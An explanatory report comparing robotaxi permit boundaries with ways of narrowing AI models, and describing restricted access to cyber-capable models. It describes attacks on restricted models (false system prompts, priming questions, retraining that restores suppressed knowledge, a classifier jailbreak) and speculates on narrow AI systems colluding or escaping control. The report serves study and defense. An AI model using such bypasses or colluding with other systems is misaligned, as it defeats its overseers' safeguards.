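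Users can sometimes get around a chatbot's filters by rewording a request, but passengers cannot get a robotaxi to leave its approved area that way. The company can change the boundary with an update because it wrote the software. The DMV therefore relies on the company's certification and on the threat of revoking its permit.

Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials can also shrink the approved area at short notice, for example by closing off the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

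### California's two permits

A company needs permission from both agencies. The DMV decides whether its vehicles may drive themselves on public roads, and the CPUC decides whether it may carry paying passengers in them. A newcomer with ordinary-sized cars must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one. Utah's prescribing pilots also loosen restrictions in stages. The company also submits a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicles are safe enough.

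To enlarge its area, the company sends the DMV an updated safety case and drives at least 25,000 test miles across the domain it wants. It follows the same procedure to add a type of road or a vehicle model, change its hours, drop a weather limit, or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph.

The test miles are weak evidence about crashes. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, by the company's estimate. At that rate, an average driver has a 9% chance of an injury crash in 25,000 miles, and a car twice as dangerous would still have about an 83% chance of finishing the test without one. The miles are more useful for finding local problems, such as a confusing junction. The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case, which the DMV may ask outside experts to help review.

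The CPUC asks for a passenger safety plan. According to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the plan must explain how passengers will find the right car, how they can reach the company during a ride, and what happens if someone outside the car is hostile. The commission itself decides on a company's first application, but its staff can later approve a larger area if the DMV has agreed and the revised plan meets the existing requirements.

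Cities have very little say over where robotaxis operate. When Waymo applied to expand into San Diego, the transit agency there objected that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, that the service would hurt taxi drivers, and that local governments should have a voice. CPUC staff ruled that none of these was a valid ground for protest, because road safety was the DMV's responsibility and the other two points belonged in a separate rule-making process. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had complained in 2023 that Waymo's permit there set no limit on area, hours or fleet size, and did not require the company to report how often its cars obstructed streets. Waymo replied to San Diego that the commission had already refused to give cities a veto, which would produce a patchwork of local rules. That concern is reasonable, but without a veto, the residents affected by an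 expansion can't stop it.

### How Waymo's area grew

Waymo obtained its present territory in California in four steps.

| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | by December 2022 | August 2023 |
| Part of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 |
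| Further parts of northern and southern California | November 2025 | August 2026 |

The CPUC took more than six months to review the last step, but less than two months for each of the previous two steps. During the longer review, its staff asked for more information on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions. The last step was also by far the largest. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* puts the approved territory at 18 counties, with roughly 40,000 square miles and 25 million residents. The permit is far broader than what Cruise's 30 cars were allowed four years earlier, covering freeways and rural roads, day and night, in rain, fog and hail.

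Waymo serves only a small part of this territory and says it will expand gradually, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). At the start of September, its service areas covered more than 860 square kilometres around San Francisco and 310 in Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Together that is about 450 square miles, or little more than 1% of the approved territory. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across the San Francisco area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In November, The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) reported that the San Diego service area had grown by 80%.

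Waymo was operating in 14 US cities by early September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It often also limits who can ride at first. In San Diego and Tampa, it began with people who had signed up in advance, then opened the service to everyone in October (Waymo's *From the road* (2026)). In California, Waymo's own service area is now the limit that matters from day to day, because the area the state has approved extends far beyond it.

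### The crash record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about three compared with about 58. The crash counts include every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

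The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road in the same counties, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo assumes 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The group also includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver in a new car. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this by using insurance claims to compare Waymo with recent car models, and it found nearly as large an advantage.

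*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. It counts only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

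Together these are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers on the city streets where they have mostly driven. They are much weaker evidence about the new territory. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven relatively little, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow. It also does not report deaths separately, because even 271 million miles are too few for a reliable comparison.

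### How Cruise lost its permit

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC let Cruise charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo won its first approval to charge for driverless rides the same day. The CPUC's draft *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) found that Cruise had met the requirements and submitted a complete passenger safety plan. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet during an investigation.

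On 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging, which officials learned about from another agency. Cruise insisted at first that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, that a bad internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars an unreasonable risk and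 because the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it put some cars back on the road with human drivers. It admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and paid a $500,000 fine. That December General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its own cars.

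The Cruise car was on an approved street in approved conditions, so the operational design domain did not prevent the injury. The permit system let the DMV stop the service quickly once it knew the facts, but learning them took longer because the DMV depended on the company for the video.

### Why the boundary could be enforced

Robotaxis are easy to monitor because they are large, marked vehicles on public streets. A crash brings witnesses, police and an ambulance, which is why Cruise's omission came to light within days. By contrast, hardly anyone sees what a person does with a language model online. A fraudulent email does not show which model wrote it. The developer may keep records of the conversation, but a regulator has to know to ask for them.

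Robotaxi failure rates can also be measured, but only if companies report their mileage. The IIHS researchers identified 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars but could not calculate a rate, because only Waymo published its driverless miles. California's new rules require companies to report mileage. General-purpose language models have no comparable unit of use, and a bad medical answer may cause harm weeks later in someone's home, where nobody connects it with the model.

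A developer can switch off a hosted language model for everyone, an advantage the model shares with robotaxis. But a robotaxi company in California needs a permit before it can carry paying passengers, and the state can withdraw that permit. Most developers can launch a chatbot without one, and regulators cannot recall copies of a model once its developer has released the weights.

Finally, riding in a Waymo doesn't teach passengers how to build one, but users of a hosted model can train another model on its answers (distillation), even though they can't take its weights. Any company that builds an equally good robotaxi must still apply to the DMV before using it in California, whereas a company that builds an equally good language model can run it from another country and serve the same customers over the internet.

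## AI models limited to one subject or task

Most language models have nothing like the map that keeps a robotaxi in its approved area, so a hospital's health chatbot will often help with a tax return too. Developers have four main ways to limit a model's scope. They can put instructions and filters around a general model, fine-tune it (train it further) to refuse other subjects, remove knowledge or keep it out of the training data, or build a specialised model from the start. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject is limited in what it is able to do, whereas filters and refusal training only limit how people can use it.

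### Instructions and filters around a general model

The easiest method is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before every user's message. In one test in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) told a model to answer only requests about sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and to refuse everything else. The model still wrote a letter to its younger self when they asked for one.

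An operator can also filter the answers. Most filters have only a record of stopping known attacks, and users tend to find new ones soon after release. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted a guarantee that would hold for every possible prompt, including those nobody has thought of yet. They call it a domain certificate. Let *L*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x*, and let *F* be the set of forbidden answers. The model has a domain certificate at level ε if:

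*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ ε for every prompt *x* and every answer *y* in *F*

Their method, VALID, gets such a certificate by comparing two models. The main model is large and general. The guide model is small, and its developers train it only on text from the permitted domain. The main model proposes an answer of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), and VALID works out how much more probable that answer is under the main model than under the guide, *G*. The user receives the answer only if:

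log₂ [*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*

The operator sets *k*, and a lower value makes the filter stricter. The limit grows with *N* because the gap between the two models widens with each token. If the answer fails, the main model tries again, up to *T* times. If every attempt fails, VALID declines the request.

The guide never sees the prompt, so clever wording can't sway it directly. Any answer that passes must have had a probability of at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*) under the main model, and the main model has at most *T* attempts. For the whole system, *M*, this gives the bound:

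*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

Emde and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a main model that gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. If the answers are ten tokens long, *k* is 2 and the main model has one attempt, the on-topic answer passes because it is twice as probable per token under the main model as under the guide, a log ratio of 1, which is below *k*. The off-topic answer is ten times as probable per token, a log ratio of about 3.3, so it fails. An attacker could look for another prompt that gets the same off-topic answer through, but the probability of that answer getting through is at most 2^20 × 0.01^10, or about 10^−14, for any prompt. VALID rejects the answer if a prompt makes the main model more likely than that to give it.

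How small ε needs to be depends on traffic. A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year, so Emde and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10^−9 for an operator who can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. But that calculation covers only one particular answer, and the same forbidden advice can be worded in countless ways. If a million versions each had a probability of 10^−9, one of them could appear every 100 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can list all forbidden answers, let alone add up their probabilities, so they check the certificate on a finite sample.

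A stricter certificate also makes the system less useful. In a medical test, the main model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the guide had 184 million. The main model alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. When only correct answers that passed the filter were counted, the score fell to 66.7% with an ε of 10^−5 and 47.7% with 10^−10. At ten requests a second, all of them perfectly chosen attacks, the weaker certificate would allow a given forbidden answer about every three hours. The stronger one would allow it about once in 32 years, but the filter would block about a third of the answers the main model got right.

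Because the guide judges an answer without the question, it can also miss some errors. "Once a year" is a good answer about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might give it to someone who asks how often to shower. The guide also captures little of a text's meaning and often can't distinguish a statement from its opposite, so VALID can keep a medical chatbot on medicine but can't tell sound medical advice from dangerous advice. VALID also leaves the main model's abilities intact, so anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

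### Fine-tuning a model to refuse

Yunis and colleagues compared the system prompt with several kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example requests with the replies it should produce, which are always refusals for unwanted subjects. Preference training shows it a better and a worse reply to each request. Circuit breakers alter the model's internal activity on unwanted requests so much that it produces nonsense. When asked for a letter to its younger self, a model with circuit breakers kept repeating "words TV". A probe is a small classifier trained to read the model's internal activity and decide whether it should answer, without changing the model itself.

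In one experiment, researchers allowed Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and writing stories. They trained it to refuse mathematics problems and requests to work out what a described function would return. They also tested kinds of request that were not in the training, such as general knowledge questions and recipes. The table gives the average share of requests that each version refused.

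| Method | Permitted requests | Unwanted requests of a kind used in training | Unwanted requests of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Every kind of training worked on the kinds of request it had covered. On other kinds, supervised fine-tuning did worse than the instruction alone, probably because the refusal examples came from only two sorts of task. When Yunis and colleagues used more varied examples, it became the best method overall. Circuit breakers did better when the examples had little variety but were hard to tune, and the probe rejected almost a fifth of the requests it should have allowed. An operator therefore has to guess what users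 will ask for, which is difficult when every subject but one is forbidden.

The researchers also attacked the restricted models, for example by inserting a second, false system prompt or by asking a permitted question first so that the model would be inclined to answer a prohibited one next. Circuit breakers and probes resisted these attacks best, but no method came close to perfect. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well refuse more reliably.

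Refusal training mostly hides a skill without removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, then trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The model soon regained the knowledge, even though the new training was unrelated to it. Someone who adapts an open-weight model for an innocent purpose could therefore remove its restrictions by accident.

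### Withholding knowledge or removing it

O'Brien and colleagues had more success when they kept models from learning the dangerous biology from the start. They compiled a list of specialist terms and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. Their strictest version left out all flagged documents. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters.

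The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer on the original test gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. To prevent such shortcuts, the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

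The filtered models also resisted tampering. After 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, they still had much less knowledge of the subject than an unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so an attacker who can afford that can probably afford more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and real weapons knowledge would probably cost more, which might stop a lone amateur but not a government.

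A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a summary of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well, so a model that can search the web may recover much of what the filter withheld. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but combining retraining with the summaries defeated every defence the researchers tried. A person who can find the right paper could also read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. A company that hosts its own model could use this weakness to its advantage by keeping sensitive biology in a separate database and letting the model consult it only when a trusted user is asking.

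Filtering seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. If so, developers can't use filtering to remove a tendency to deceive. It is also unclear how well filtering works on stronger models. The unfiltered model in the experiment scored only about 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

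A filtered model is also still general, with one subject missing. To get a model that knows only one subject, developers could instead take a general model and remove everything else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this by pruning, which meant deleting the neurons that seemed to matter least for the skill they wanted, then briefly retraining what was left. They began with small networks that had learned two unrelated groups of puzzles, and pruned as much as they could while keeping one group. A little retraining often brought back part of the other, because the two skills shared neurons. When they first trained the network on the wanted puzzles with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero before pruning, they could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

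They then pruned a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, to specialise it in the programming language Python. For a given size, pruning needed less data than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from a larger model. But deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests the model has no separate set of Python neurons. Michaud and his co-authors also acknowledge that they did not test what the pruned model could still do outside Python. Their results are good evidence that pruning can produce small programming models with less data, but not that such models have lost any dangerous skills.

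### Building a specialised model from the start

The surest way to make a model narrow is to train it on one subject alone, because it can't reveal what it never learned. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme example, their model Mini-Enedina, which analyses how beams bend under load and can't discuss poetry or politics. It has 37.5 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the models in the biology experiment. It learned from the output of physics software that engineers had already validated, so its training data contained no jokes, misconceptions or science fiction.

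Leitão Filho and colleagues report a perplexity of 1.08, where 1 would mean the model predicted every token with certainty. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text, but an engineer would also want to know how often the final figures are wrong. The example is modest because the software that produced the training data can already solve the problem. AlphaFold is a more impressive specialized model, since scientists could previously find protein shapes only by slow experiments.

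Some narrow skills may be very hard to learn without broader training. Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial puzzle in which a network is given a string of ones and zeros and must determine whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. They trained 40 networks on only a hard version, which involved 16 positions, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. When they also included four easy versions, each covering four of the 16 positions, 27 of the 40 networks learned the hard one, most within 200 million examples. A network that has solved the four easy versions only has to combine their results to solve the hard one.

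The researchers call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car does not have to be trained on general text. But the result may help explain why the best AI systems for mathematics or programming are general. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, likewise think that learning many subjects lets a model reason by analogy between them. They suggest that a safe general system could write training examples for a narrow one, in a domain chosen to exclude dangerous skills. This could give the narrow model some of the benefit of breadth, but someone would first have to build the general system and keep it safe.

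### Whether a narrow model is less able to escape

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to become dangerously independent: intelligence, goals of its own and the means to act in the world. Removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control. A narrow model lacks much of the required intelligence. A system that plays chess or finds tumours in scans can be far better than any person at its task without any knowledge of hacking or persuasion, which it would need to escape. Its owners can also limit its means to act, for example by connecting it only to a car's controls or a laboratory robot.

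This argument is stronger for some of the four methods than for others. It fits Mini-Enedina and AlphaFold well. It doesn't apply to a general model behind a filter, which retains the ability to write an attack on a computer network even if it is certified for medicine. It also doesn't apply to a model that merely lacks knowledge of virology, because such a model can still program. A model that specialises in software engineering, one of the most popular specialities, learns some of the skills that would be most useful for escaping. Bengio and colleagues accept that the domain has to be chosen carefully.

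Bengio and colleagues also warn that two narrow systems may cooperate at people's expense, without anyone having programmed them to, if that makes it easier for each to reach its goals. One might be good at persuasion and the other at writing code, so that together they have abilities that neither has alone. This prediction comes from game theory and assumes that the systems have goals and want to preserve themselves. Keeping them on separate networks would make cooperation harder, but companies that use teams of AI agents connect them on purpose. A narrow system might also find a way to build a more capable version of itself. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider the safest AI to be one that pursues no goals and only estimates how likely its answers are to be true.

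A drug-discovery model, like the expert virology system that worries Aguirre, can also do harm without leaving its subject. In 2022, researchers showed that one could propose toxic molecules. A domain certificate would not help much, because a guide model trained on pharmacology papers would probably rate a description of a poison as ordinary text, and VALID would let it through. Data filtering is better suited because it can remove a dangerous topic from within a useful subject. In drug discovery, however, the two overlap heavily, and a model trained without toxicity data can't warn a chemist that a promising drug is poisonous.

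### Rules written for single-purpose tools

Narrow systems are easier to test, as in Utah's acne pilot, and official rules for AI often rely on this. Relins and Birks (2026) show this for policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. Under official guidance, police AI should generally have known accuracy, limited bias, understandable results and clear responsibility. These standards suit a tool that decides whether two photographs show the same face. Testers can compare its errors between ethnic groups and tell officers how far to trust a match.

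Suppose a police force uses a general model to summarise witness statements. There is no single correct summary to check against, and a summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Bias may show up in word choice, such as describing one group as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" for the same behaviour. If an officer asks why a particular detail was stressed, the model will generate a fluent explanation that may have little to do with how it produced the text. The usual remedy is to have a person check the result, but an officer can only find omissions by reading the statements, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

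Relins and Birks go too far in concluding that human review of such work is incoherent. An officer can check each claim in a summary against the page it came from faster than they could write the summary, though this won't reveal omissions. The objections about accuracy and bias apply mainly to free text. If a general model only sorts emergency calls into five categories, testers can mark each decision right or wrong and compare error rates between groups, much as they would for a narrow tool.

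Relins and Birks would still regulate the call sorter as a general system, because they think the distinction must follow "the model, not the wrapper". If a general model performs even one step in a longer process, they would treat the whole process as general. By that standard, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO would count as general if any of the models it coordinates is. The standard takes account of how easily a task can change, though it may seem excessive for simple sorting. A police force that has a general model for sorting calls can use it to assess suspects the next day by rewriting the prompt. Repurposing a narrow model, such as a face-matching tool, would be slower and more visible, because the force would need new data, new engineers and probably a new budget, and each of those gives someone a chance to object.

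Relins and Birks recommend that police forces use a narrow tool wherever a workable one exists, and record their reasons when they choose a general model instead. They accept that often no such tool will exist, because the data is missing or the cost is too high. They also want forces to pause operational use of general models until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks, because a force will find it hard to withdraw a system once its staff depend on it and its leaders have promised savings.

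## Cyber-capable models released only to approved users

Anthropic restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview because it could hardly have made the model safe by limiting it to one subject. The model is general-purpose, and Anthropic attributes its skill at breaking into computers to the same programming and reasoning ability that makes it useful for ordinary work. OpenAI and Google later restricted access to their own models in much the same way, and in June 2026 the US government was twice involved in choosing the users.

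### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, perhaps with less care about who used them, so it wanted the owners of important software to fix the flaws in it first.

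One of those flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. The software's maintainers had patched all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

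Partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code or testing their networks with simulated attacks. Anthropic asked them to share as much of what they learned as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release equally capable models once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

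Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to the model through a vendor's environment on the day it was made. An access restriction depends on the security of every outside company that can reach the model, and each expansion adds more companies.

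### What the partners found

Anthropic and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

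Anthropic published no independent check of the 10,000, but it published one for a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms did most of the checking. The table shows the status of the serious flaws from that scan as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
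| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

About 90% of the flaws that people checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the same 62% rate applied to the partners' total, it would still exceed 6,000. Some of the 530 reports were sent unchecked because certain maintainers asked to receive them immediately.

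The model had made finding flaws much easier than fixing them. Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, were already swamped with poor bug reports written by AI. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In early June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws as fixed, a count that seems to include less serious ones. Some fixes may have gone unnoticed, and most maintainers were still within the 90 days that the industry customarily allows before a flaw is made public. Companies that owned their code moved faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy.

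### A public version after nine weeks

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, on condition that each met its security requirements. Many came from industries barely represented in the first group, such as power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

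In the same announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it could not offer such abilities to everyone without highly robust safeguards. It said it had not yet built these safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of that class to the public.

The model came in two versions, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. If a Fable user asks for help breaking into a server, a classifier (a separate AI system that detects dangerous requests) blocks Fable's answer and passes the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Other classifiers cover most of biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. Anthropic set the classifiers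 to be overcautious, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos users could ask about hacking without being blocked. Anthropic keeps both groups' conversations for 30 days to look for misuse.

Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, and outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute did make some progress towards one in a brief test. Still, the two announcements are hard to reconcile, and no outside body had to agree that the safeguards were ready. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the release came just over a week after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Dianne Na Penn, who manages products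 for Anthropic's research division, told Nolan that greater confidence in the safeguards was very much the reason for the timing.

Before the release on 9 June, someone outside the programme had to break into an approved account or environment to use a Mythos-class model. Afterwards, anyone could open an account, and only the classifiers and the model's training to refuse kept them from using its full abilities.

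### The export order of 12 June

Three days later the US government restricted access again, much more tightly. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

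The order allowed American citizens to keep using both models. But it also covered foreigners inside the United States, under the deemed-export rule, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality while answering a request. If a bank in Chicago had connected Fable 5 to its code editor, for example, American and German employees would send requests through the same account, and automated tools would send some requests without any person involved. Anthropic had to comply immediately and could not let even its own foreign employees use the models, so it cut off everyone that evening.

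Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the Thursday night before the order, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, they then gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat they did not describe. The letter arrived shortly before half past five, and users had lost access by about ten o'clock.

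### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order. The administration reportedly feared that hostile hackers could use a jailbreak to reach the abilities Anthropic had tried to block. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" for dismissing the Amazon finding as isolated.

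Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It argued that no developer could release a new model if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to recall one. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and fair process set out in law.

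Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) showing that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Outside experts largely sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, read an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He added that if the administration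 wanted to beat China in AI, this was about the dumbest thing it could do. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report, which Anthropic had shown her.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about this technique. Officials had better reason to worry about jailbreaks in general, because Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and anyone who used it on Fable would have something close to Mythos. But a nationality rule was a poor response to either problem, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as well as foreign ones can, and the order as written also excluded a Canadian hospital's security team.

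### The return in stages

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). For the next few days, only the version without cyber safeguards was back in use. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted the classifiers.

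The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he kept the power to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". Anthropic's partners abroad had particular reason to agree, because on 9 July Mythos 5 was still available only to certain American organisations.

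Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company says the classifier protects against something that weaker models could already do, and that it interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, the government's testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the change.

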